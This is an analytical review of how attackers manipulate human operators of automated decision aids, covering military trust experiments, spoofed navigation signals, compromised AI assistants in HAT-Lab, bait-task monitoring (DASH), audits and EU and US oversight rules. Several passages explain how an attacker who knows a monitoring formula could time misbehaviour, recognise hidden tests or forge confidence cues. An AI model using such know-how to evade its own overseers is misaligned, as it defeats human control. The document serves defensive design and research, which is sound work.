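Operators can choose which outputs to check by relying on the aid's past record or by asking where a wrong answer would most help an enemy. Both methods catch the same number of random faults, but the second works much better against an enemy. A careful operator might check the important outputs first anyway, because mistakes there do more harm. However, a suspicious operator has reason to check even an aid with a perfect record, whereas one who relies on the record does not. Suspicion loses this advantage if the operator misjudges what the enemy wants or has no independent way to check.

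People might also react more strongly to sabotage than to an ordinary fault. Ann Bisantz and Younho Seong tested experimentally whether the cause of a failure affects how far people trust and use an aid. *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) reports some support for their theory of what shapes trust. Fields's *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust* (2001) still listed, as a topic for future research, whether a deliberate malfunction damages trust more, or for longer, than an accidental one.

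### Forged aircraft and a false report of an attack

Fields ran experiments for a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology to test how people behave when an enemy forges the information they see. In the first experiment, 56 operators from an airborne radar (AWACS) unit each defended an area in a simulated air battle. The experimenters told them that the computer always identified aircraft correctly, but that an enemy might tamper with the network carrying its data.

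Five minutes into the game, everyone received a message about an attempted attack on the network, which its defenders believed they had stopped. About ten seconds later, two new aircraft appeared. In two of the four groups, the display showed a friendly aircraft as hostile and a hostile one as friendly. Operators could ask an AWACS crew to confirm any aircraft's identity. Twenty operators destroyed the disguised friendly aircraft. Three became suspicious, asked the crew, and learned that it was friendly.

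The forged tracks had no significant effect on whether operators asked for confirmation. Some told Fields afterwards that they had been too busy to ask or had forgotten that they could. The scoring also discouraged requests, because each one lost the operator 5 points, while destroying a friendly aircraft lost 100. Asking was therefore worthwhile only if an aircraft marked hostile had more than a 5 per cent chance of being friendly. An operator who thought forgeries were rarer than that had a sensible reason not to ask, even if the warning should have raised that estimate.

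Fields then simplified the game for 38 officers, most of whom did not work in command and control. The experimenter introduced two people as the network's attacker and defender and sent them to another room, where they did nothing. Nearly all the officers later said they had believed the two were playing those roles. Before each shot, the officers rated their confidence that the target was hostile, from 1 to 5. Some faced four friendly aircraft disguised as hostile, but their average confidence was practically the same as that of officers who faced none (p = 0.97).

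The average covered the whole game, including ratings from before the first forgery, so it could hide a brief loss of confidence. The score also rewarded high ratings on correct identifications, which may have led some officers to rate strategically. Contrary to Fields's prediction, officers who had heard that the defender was 97 per cent effective were less confident than those who had heard 57 per cent. The evidence is weak (p = 0.08), but Fields suggests that officers with high expectations of the defender felt let down when things went wrong.

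A second thesis from the same institute tested the effect of a warning alone. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, gave 40 graduate students and trainee officers a simulation in which software recommended how to direct their aircraft. Half of them read beforehand that an attack had temporarily disabled the system, and that it was working again but its recommendations might be unreliable. Nobody had tampered with it. Half of each group also handled about two and a half times as many aircraft as the other half.

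| Condition | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Low workload, no attack reported | 4.72 | 82% |
| Low workload, attack reported | 3.54 | 42% |
| High workload, no attack reported | 4.90 | 84% |
| High workload, attack reported | 3.38 | 62% |

When workload was low, being told about an attack halved people's use of a reliable aid. When workload was high, use fell by only 22 percentage points, although people trusted the aid no more than the less busy group did. They apparently used advice they doubted because they could not keep up without it.

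With ten people in each condition, the effect of workload is uncertain. Among those who had read about an attack, the busier group used the aid significantly more. The warning had a smaller effect at high workload than at low workload, but this stricter comparison falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.055, calculated from Daly's averages and variance).

Daly notes that the results contradict Fields's, but the two theses tested different things. All of Fields's participants received a warning, so comparing the groups measures only the added effect of the forged tracks. Daly compared people who had read about an attack with people who had not. Together, the theses suggest that people may react strongly to hearing about an attack and hardly at all to the attack itself, which would hurt a defender in both cases. An enemy could spread a rumour to make operators stop relying on a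 good aid, as in Thompson's account of attacks on trust. An enemy who had corrupted the aid could keep its operators busy so that they went on using it despite their doubts.

### Suspicion without an alert

Software that watches for cyberattacks could spare operators from constant suspicion. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) tested such software with 32 Air Force officers who operated an unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios. The software, called a "sentinel", could alert them to an attack, but it sometimes missed one or raised a false alarm.

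Greater suspicion was associated with worse performance, measured by how desirable the officers' responses were and how long they took. The officers grew more suspicious when there was an attack, with or without an alert, but not when there was an alert alone. When an attack came without an alert, they looked for more information, took longer, and then disagreed widely about what to do. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2 per cent of the responses in those scenarios as less desirable and counted 21.9 per cent as over-reliance. When the sentinel raised a false alarm, 95.3 per cent of responses were highly desirable.

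These percentages would fit 64 responses of each kind, two from each officer, which would make them 11, 14 and 61 responses. The experiment does not show that suspicion made the officers perform badly, because an attack that the sentinel misses is harder to deal with, and that difficulty could have caused both the suspicion and the poor decisions. Response time was also part of the performance measure, so an officer who paused to investigate scored worse even if the pause was wise.

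The results do show that suspicion was not enough, because the officers often sensed that something was wrong but did not know what to do about it, and some still relied too much on the system. An alert may have helped by showing them where to look. The officers' good responses to false alarms are encouraging, but they faced so few that they had little chance to develop the fatigue that led pilots in Smith and colleagues' simulator to switch off their warnings.

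Whether a delay matters depends on the task. The driver of a stationary vehicle may be able to investigate for several minutes with little harm. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about one minute, and even a suspicious crew would have had to decide what to do when it ran out.

### Whether military users rely on AI too much

Training people to be more suspicious makes most sense if they start out too trusting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested that assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog.

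*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The difference in approval rates also does not show whether participants were right to be more hesitant about the AI system's information.

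Work by the Australian Army Research Centre had similar findings. Participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations, and the results suggested that people may sometimes ignore an AI aid's data entirely. Some early reports about Israel's war in Gaza described the opposite problem, with operators approving an AI system's targets within seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) that those reports are probably incorrect.

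Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

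In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to answer correctly, cadets made an error by following the AI 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

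The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. These figures probably overstate aversion a great deal. They seem to cover every easy round with AI advice, so a cadet who answered correctly, received matching AI advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 the paper counts.

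The cadets' advantage on automation bias holds despite this problem. Wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. The cadets probably gave more right first answers, since they scored 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52, yet they abandoned fewer of them.

### Why these results do not show resistance to attack

Nobody in the Israeli or West Point experiments was trying to deceive the participants. The wrong advice at West Point came at random, whereas an attacker would choose when to give it and in which cases. Cadets who can resist random errors on easy pictures might still accept a planned error when they cannot read the picture themselves.

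The cadets also responded more than the public did to how well tested an adviser was said to be. The experimenters described each adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing tests. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still undergoing tests, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and in ordinary life it would be, because testing is usually some evidence of reliability. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An attacker who could forge an aid's test record might therefore influence the cadets more than the public.

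Algorithm aversion does not protect against attack either. An attacker who wants a good targeting aid to go unused has an easier task if its users already prefer human sources, and Magruder's principle suggests reinforcing that preference. An attacker who wants users to accept a false target could instead supply the kind of detail that made the Israeli participants more willing to trust the AI. The experiment did not include false details, but elsewhere persuasive explanations have increased people's trust in wrong answers.

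A force could suffer from both problems at once. Its operators might reject AI recommendations that would cause heavy civilian casualties, where the stakes are obvious, but approve routine ones with little scrutiny. An attacker would then disguise an important decision as a routine one.

### What training achieves

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps explain the cadets' results, but they did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point selects its students, and those in the study knew more about AI than the public did. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The comparison is consistent with a benefit from training, but it cannot separate the effect of training from these other differences.

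Resisting wrong advice may not require a low opinion of AI in general. The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a measure of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1), although they worried more about its dangers and were less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

A brief introduction to AI may make operators easier to mislead than no training at all. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, where people who have learned a little become overconfident. If that pattern holds, an organisation would need to train operators well past the beginner stage.

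Training on the particular system may also protect operators better than general lessons about computers. In both of Fields's experiments, people's trust in computers in operational settings predicted their behaviour better than their general trust in computers did, though neither result was strong (p = 0.07 and 0.08). Fields thought training could make commanders more sceptical and more likely to verify information, but warned that the extra time needed for verification might make this a liability.

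Warnings have had a modest effect. In HAT-Lab, Li, Dai and colleagues' simulated workplace, people who saw only a general disclaimer noticed 8.6 per cent of attacks. Those who saw stronger warnings noticed an estimated 17 to 23 per cent, so they still missed roughly four attacks in five. This estimate is calculated from the overall rate, and it is a range because the paper gives two different sizes for the disclaimer group.

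Without an honest assistant for comparison, nobody knows whether the warnings also made people doubt good output. This matters because people who have only become more cautious can appear to have become better at spotting bad output. Suppose an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, and operators accept 90 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. After a course, they accept 70 and 40 per cent. In 1,000 answers, they now accept 40 fewer wrong ones, which would look like success in a test made up entirely of attacks, but they also reject 160 more right ones. The course has lowered their trust in right and wrong answers alike, and they are no better at telling them apart. Daly's warning had a similar drawback, since every recommendation that people rejected because of it came from an aid that nobody had tampered with.

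A better training course would lower acceptance of wrong answers while leaving acceptance of right ones almost unchanged. Trainees probably need to practice on a mix of sound and forged output for this, and then find out which was which. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for most misleading confidence displays when they had immediate feedback. Without feedback, people can learn the wrong lesson from experience, as did the HAT-Lab participants who noticed nothing wrong and came away trusting AI more.

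Practice with failures may also help because operators who train only on a system that works have little chance to learn what failure looks like. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But exercises with conspicuous or random failures may not prepare operators for an attacker who causes one subtle failure at a critical moment.

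The experiments by Fields and Daly each took place in a single session of about two hours or less, so they don't show how long caution lasts. Gao and Lee's model of trust gives a rough estimate. Suppose a briefing cuts an operator's trust from 0.9 to 0.5, and the aid then performs well enough to support trust of 0.9. If each new experience counts for 5 per cent, about what the memory experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* implied, trust is back above 0.7 after 14 outputs. An operator who handles dozens of outputs a day would lose half of the added caution before the end of the first shift.

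Real people may remember a frightening briefing for longer than that. But an attacker waiting for the right moment lets the aid work normally, and every good output gives operators another reason to relax. Good performance is a sound reason to worry less about ordinary faults but not about sabotage, so training would have to teach operators to treat the two differently. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) describes two questionnaires that could help test whether training does this. One measures a person's general tendency to be suspicious, and the other how suspicious they are at a given moment. Successful training would raise scores on the second when there were signs of tampering, without permanently raising scores on the first.

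## Oversight designs that resist manipulation

Training relies on operators to notice an attack. An organisation can also reduce this reliance, for example by checking the aid against a separate instrument or by limiting what a single approval can trigger. These safeguards need rigorous testing because attackers can study them too.

In 1883, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to oversight, Kerckhoffs's principle means that a design must still work when the attacker knows how operators decide. A rule of accepting any recommendation with a confidence score above 90 per cent fails this test, because anyone who knows the rule and can alter the score controls the decision.

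An oversight design can withstand an attacker who has read its manual only if it relies on something the attacker still doesn't know or can't control. This could be a cryptographic key, an instrument the attacker can't reach, or a random choice made at the last moment. If the designer can't name such a thing, the design probably depends on keeping operators' habits secret.

### Signed readings

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Civil GPS signals had no such protection when researchers misled the crew of the White Rose of Drachs. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, now offers it through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

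Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, explain how it works:

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data, such as its orbit and the time, along with a short tag computed from the data and a secret key.
2. Later, it broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver recomputes the tag. If the two tags match, the data came from someone who had the key before its release.
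4. To check the key, the receiver puts it through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The result should be the key released before it. The first key in the chain carries a digital signature.

An attacker may know all of this and still be unable to work out the next key. But once a key is public, anyone can use it to make a valid tag, so the receiver has to reject data that arrive too late. It compares the time in the signal with its own clock, usually allowing a difference of 30 seconds.

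Wang and colleagues tested two commercial receivers and two software-based ones. All four accepted false positions as authenticated when the researchers falsified both the receiver's clock and the signal. The cryptography was intact, but the receivers checked only that the clock and signal times agreed, without verifying that either was correct.

OSNMA also does not protect against jamming. It authenticates each signal's contents but not the signal's travel time, which a receiver uses to calculate its position. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) therefore does not guarantee that position. Unless certified equipment complements the service, users may rely on it only where a failure could not hurt anyone.

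Another service will authenticate the timing of one Galileo signal. Internal tests began in December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gives 2026 as the target for encrypting that signal on nearly all the satellites.

The main cost is new equipment, since old receivers don't use the tags. EU regulation has helped by requiring, since December 2025, that every newly registered truck and bus carry a tachograph (the device that records driving times) with OSNMA built in.

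A signature proves where data came from, not that they are true. If the infected controllers at Natanz had signed the values they sent to the screens, the recorded readings would still have had valid signatures. Signing inside the pressure sensors would have been better, but a sensor with falsified calibration would have signed the wrong pressure. An attacker can also make authentication fail on purpose. A crew that sees "not authenticated" all day either loses its navigation aid or learns to ignore the message.

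### Channels that fail in different ways

A second source of information is most useful when an attacker would have to defeat it separately. If one instrument takes 10 days of work to falsify and another takes 50, fooling an operator who compares them takes 60 days. But if both instruments depend on a clock that takes 5 days to falsify, an attacker who knows the design will target the clock and need only 5 days.

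The number of sources is a poor measure of protection because several sources can depend on the same input. The yacht's dead reckoning used GPS to estimate the current, and the alarms at Natanz received the same forged values as the screens. An organisation has to trace each source back through its software, network, power supply and sensors to find what the sources share. Two instruments of the same make can have the same weakness even if they are not connected. A second person looking at the same forged display does not provide an independent check.

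A system that draws on several data sources also has to compare them. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes the two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, the first of which killed 189 people. A sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the airflow gave a false reading, and the flight-control software repeatedly put the aircraft into a dive. The aircraft had a second such sensor, but the software did not compare the two. Nobody had attacked the system, but an attacker would have needed to falsify only one sensor's reading to cause the same failure.

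When two sources disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. If the rule is to stop using both, an attacker can disable a good aid by corrupting whatever the crew compares it with. In Lebiere and colleagues' simulation, sabotaging the human commander instead drove the operator towards the less reliable assistant. Organisations do better to choose a safe response to disagreement in advance. A crew unsure of their ship's position can slow down and keep further from land. The Patriot crew in 2003 had no equally safe choice, because they could have been killed if they had held fire and the missile had been real.

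### Test cases hidden in real work

The best-known hidden test is threat image projection, which is used in airport baggage screening. The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener responds as they would to a real threat and then learns that it was a test. Supervisors find out how many of the test threats each screener catches. Screeners also see threats much more often, which matters because people tend to miss things that almost never appear.

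An organisation can test whether users of a decision aid catch its mistakes by inserting recommendations known to be wrong among the real ones. The tests can work even if attackers know they exist, as long as nobody can tell which cases are tests, so random selection is essential. If the test images shown to security screeners have unnaturally sharp edges, for example, the screeners may learn to spot tests instead of weapons. An attacker who can recognise a test can also behave well until it is over.

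Tests can also lead operators to mistake real errors for exercises. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 1,000 real outputs, and the organisation adds 20 wrong outputs as tests. Because 20 of the 21 errors are tests, an operator who spots one has good reason to think it isn't real. Operators therefore have to treat every error as real until someone tells them otherwise. The software that inserts the tests also needs protection, because an attacker could alter a program that adds guns to images so that it hides real ones.

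Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, extend hidden tests to a whole team. They simulated a surveillance mission in which ground vehicles take photographs, an AI system classifies them and a human analyst helps when the system is unsure. An attacker could take over any of them. The command centre sets "bait tasks" to which it already knows the answer, such as a planted object for a vehicle to photograph or a previously checked image for the analyst. It gives each team member a trust score:

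T = (C + 10) / (N + 10) · e^(−0.001t)

N is the number of tasks the member has completed, C is the number on which it agreed with the consensus, and t is time. A score below 0.3 triggers a bait task. If the member passes, its score resets to 1. If it fails, the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI system or replaces the analyst.

This formula is a poor way to decide whom to test, judged by Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works. If t counts tasks, a new member that is wrong every time gets its first bait task after 23 errors. A member that starts with 100 correct answers can then make 170 errors in a row before its score falls below 0.3, and one that is wrong on every other task can go about 530 tasks before that happens. An attacker who knows the formula also knows when to expect a test, and passing it resets the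 member's record. Setting bait tasks at random, whatever the member's score, would remove most of this advantage.

Bait tasks seemed to help in the simulation. When team members were at their most vulnerable, the team completed more than 80 per cent of its missions with bait tasks and about 60 per cent without. The paper gives the success rate under heavy attack as 80, 70 and 60 per cent in different places, compared with less than 10 per cent for a team with no defences. Operating costs were 20 to 30 per cent higher than for the other designs, and about 50 per cent higher at peak vulnerability. But the simulated attackers succeeded at fixed rates and never tried to recognise the bait.

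Replacing an analyst after one wrong answer also punishes honest mistakes. An analyst who gets 5 per cent of test images wrong has a 64 per cent chance of being replaced within 20 tests (1 − 0.95²⁰). A more forgiving rule would keep good analysts but leave a compromised one in place for longer.

Hidden tests also reveal only the kinds of failure that the testers thought to look for. If an attacker has set up an aid to misread one particular aircraft, it will pass every test that doesn't include that aircraft or something very similar.

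### The operator's judgement first

If operators record their own answer before they see the aid's, a forged output cannot influence that answer. Even an attacker who knows the procedure would need another way to influence the operator's judgement. A disagreement between the two answers can then trigger a closer look.

Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the operator is right 80 per cent of the time, the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 23 per cent of cases (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95). If an attacker makes the aid wrong on a case chosen at random, the operator disagrees with it 80 per cent of the time. Reviewing every disagreement, or about a quarter of all decisions, would therefore expose four in five of these attacks, provided the reviewers can find the right answer.

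An attacker who knows the procedure will choose harder cases. On questions where the operator does no better than chance, the disagreement rule exposes only half the attacks. The rule also fails if the forged data reach the operator by another route. Even if the Patriot crew had given their opinions first, they would still have been looking at the radar track of an aircraft descending towards them.

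The evidence for having operators answer before they see the aid's recommendation is indirect. In the soldier-spotting experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students who saw the detector's verdict first tended to follow its errors, while most of those who answered first later chose their own answers over those of a much better detector. Answering first may therefore lead operators to reject good advice instead of following bad advice. That is worthwhile where following a bad recommendation is the greater danger, but it helps an attacker who wants operators to reject a good aid. Such an attacker could target easy cases, as Lu and colleagues did with their bird photographs.

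Asking operators to judge a case before they see the software's output takes time and is not always possible. Security analysts cannot judge thousands of network events before the software picks out the suspicious ones. They can judge an alert before they see its severity score, but they never see the events the software left out.

### Warnings that are easy to act on

A warning can interrupt an operator who would otherwise accept the output. In HAT-Lab, the simulated workplace with compromised AI assistants, 8.6 per cent of people noticed something wrong when they saw a general disclaimer. That share rose to 20.0 per cent with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0 per cent with an alert that stopped the work until the person acknowledged it. The paper's tables list only 60 people in each of the last two groups, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The share who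 correctly identified the attack apparently rose from 2.7 per cent with the disclaimer to 17.2 per cent with the interrupting alert.

The alert helped much more on some tasks than on others:

| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Taxi fares | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Anyone can reread a letter or open a search result, but checking a fare means finding the real price somewhere else. Each percentage in the right-hand column is probably based on about 20 people, so 15 per cent would be three people. The explanation is plausible despite the small samples, and it suggests that an alert should come with the means to check it, such as a link to the original document.

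The comparison favors the interrupting alert, which appeared when the assistant's output was suspicious. Every task contained an attack, so the software did not have to tell attacks from normal work and people did not have to deal with false alarms. A real alert needs a detector, and an attacker who knows what triggers it can avoid triggering it or trigger it constantly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the user.

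Participants who missed the attack often reported a larger rise in trust if they had seen one of the stronger warnings. One said the alerts had "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was well guarded, which makes a missing warning more dangerous.

Reminders on every answer and alerts on suspicious ones fail Kerckhoffs's test if they are the only defence. They give the operator a moment to check, but the operator can expose a forgery only by checking against a source the attacker has not tampered with.

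### Limits on a single approval

An organisation can also assume that some manipulated approvals will get through, and limit the harm each can do. A bank can cap the size of a payment, and a weapon can require a new decision for each launch. Such a limit holds even if the attacker knows exactly what it is, because it does not depend on what the operator believes. However, the attacker must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces it.

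In April 2003, a single order to ready the Patriot launchers led to the loss of an American F/A-18. Requiring a separate order to fire would have given the crew one more chance to stop.

Splitting a large action into several approvals helps if each one gives the operator a new chance to notice the deception. If each forged request has a 90 per cent chance of success, an attacker has only a 59 per cent chance of getting five independent approvals (0.9⁵) and a 35 per cent chance of getting ten. If the same person approves all ten from the same forged screen, the chance may stay close to 90 per cent. Ten requests can also cause approval fatigue. It's better to require few approvals and to get them from different people who have different information.

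Attackers can get around a limit on individual requests by making many small ones, so the limit has to apply to the running total as well. Some harmful actions, such as firing one missile at one aircraft, need only a single approval and can't be divided into smaller requests.

### What random audits can catch

Auditors can check a random sample of decisions after operators have made them. If they check a share *a* of all decisions and *n* are manipulated, the chance of checking at least one manipulated decision is about

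P = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

A random audit of 10 per cent of decisions has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of 20 manipulated decisions. If only one decision is manipulated, the chance is 10 per cent.

| Share of decisions audited | 1 manipulated | 5 manipulated | 20 manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |

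These figures hold only if the auditor always recognises a manipulated decision. If the auditor recognises only half of them, a 10 per cent audit is as effective as a 5 per cent one, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 falls to 64 per cent. Even a perfect auditor finds only two of the 20 on average, possibly after the harm is done. Audits are therefore a good way to reveal a campaign but a poor way to stop a single decisive attack.

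Audits of employees or taxpayers work partly by deterrence. A person does better to stay honest when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss if caught, is greater than the gain from cheating. A small audit can therefore deter someone who would lose a career. But a foreign intelligence service that attacks from its own territory may lose almost nothing when auditors find a forged reading, so even certain detection may not deter it.

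Such an attacker may still value secret access that took years to obtain and that discovery would end. This gives the attacker some reason to be careful while the access has future uses, but none before a final, decisive attack, after which the attacker no longer needs it.

Auditors can do better by concentrating on the most important decisions and checking them before anyone acts on them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are critical and the auditors have time for 100 checks. If they check all 50 critical decisions and spread the other 50 checks at random over the routine ones, they will examine any manipulated critical decision. However, their chance of finding at least one of 20 manipulated routine decisions falls to about two in three, from 88 per cent if all 100 checks were random. An attacker who knows the rule will try to make a critical decision look routine, so auditors still need the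 random checks and must prevent the attacker from influencing which decisions count as critical.

### The dispute over transparency

Human-factors specialists recommend transparency cues, which let operators adjust their trust before a failure instead of after one. The objection is that an attacker can forge each new cue, and a forged cue may persuade operators who would have been wary of an answer shown without cues.

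In Lebiere and colleagues' simulation, a simulated operator could rely on an automated assistant or ask a slower human commander for help. When the operator had one cue to the assistant's reliability, only about 48 per cent of its requests to the commander came when the assistant would have been wrong. With two cues, the share rose to 81 per cent, so the operator wasted far less time on unnecessary help.

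When the assistant then began to fail at random without any change in the cues, the two-cue figure fell by about 10 percentage points but stayed well above the one-cue figure, which did not change. Simulated operators who had learned with two cues and then lost one also used the commander more accurately than those who had only ever had one cue, so they retained some of what they had learned from the missing cue.

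The failures in the simulation were random, but an attacker would choose when to cause them. The simulation did not include an attacker who could forge both cues on the decisions that mattered. Such an attacker would benefit from the operator's well-founded confidence in those cues.

The dispute may be more about where information comes from than how much to show. If an aid produces a confidence figure, an explanation and a green light from the same corrupted data, each gives the operator another reason to believe the same false result. A photograph from another camera, or the original document behind a summary, gives the operator something to check the aid against. Displays that pass Kerckhoffs's test help operators find errors for themselves. A display that only tells operators how confident to be passes the test only if the attacker cannot alter it.

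Konaev and colleagues consider transparency and similar features necessary but not sufficient for calibrated trust, because trust also depends on the people and the situation.

Some researchers would have software manage the operator's trust. Lebiere and colleagues suggest that a model like theirs could estimate how much an operator trusts an aid and adjust the amount of information on the display, which might limit the damage from an attack. Christianson and colleagues want armed forces to consider monitoring operators as well as the AI, much as some cars use cameras to check that the driver is watching the road. Such a monitor could detect when an operator starts approving everything within two seconds, a change the operator might miss.

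But a system like this would keep a running estimate of when the operator was least likely to check. Lu and colleagues had to write a program to infer that from people's behaviour. An attacker who could read the system's estimate would not need such a program, and one who could change the estimate might make the display reassure operators just as the aid began to fail.

Monitoring an operator's trust looks easier to defend than adjusting it automatically. A monitor can report to a supervisor over a separate network and have no control over the operator's display, so an attacker who broke into it would learn something useful but could not change what the operator sees. A system that adjusts trust must be able to influence the operator, so protecting it matters as much as protecting the aid.

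### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as safety components in some products. Companies that supply these systems must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of "automation bias".

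These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for the regulated products in Annex I.

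Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they criticise how it does so. The Act calls for awareness of the bias without directly regulating the risk that overseers will act on it. It places that duty on the company that supplies the system, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses it and depends partly on how that organisation arranges the work. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

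Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not unjustified distrust, although its requirement that overseers can interpret the output correctly could cover both.

One provision requires more than awareness. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Having two people check the result helps guard against one person's carelessness, but it helps against a forged match only if at least one of them sees evidence that did not come from the system.

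Article 14 does not mention deliberate manipulation of the overseer. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. That would cover a break-in that changed a confidence display. It would probably not cover a false rumour that the system had been hacked, which exploits no weakness in the software but could still stop people from using it. The Act addresses overseers' bias and outside attacks separately, but does not address outsiders who exploit that bias.

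The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not fix the level, which depends on the weapon and the situation. It covers weapons, so an aid that only sorts intelligence reports may fall outside it. The department's ethical principles for AI apply more widely and, as Konaev and colleagues note, make humans responsible for the outcomes of AI systems in and out of combat.

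The directive addresses enemy action more fully than Article 14 does. It lists spoofing, decoys and cyberattacks among the causes of failure, and it calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. But it treats the enemy mainly as a threat to the weapon's performance and does not name the operator's trust as a target. Testers could satisfy its wording by attacking the sensors and software, without testing whether an adversary who had read the crew's manual could manipulate the crew into firing.
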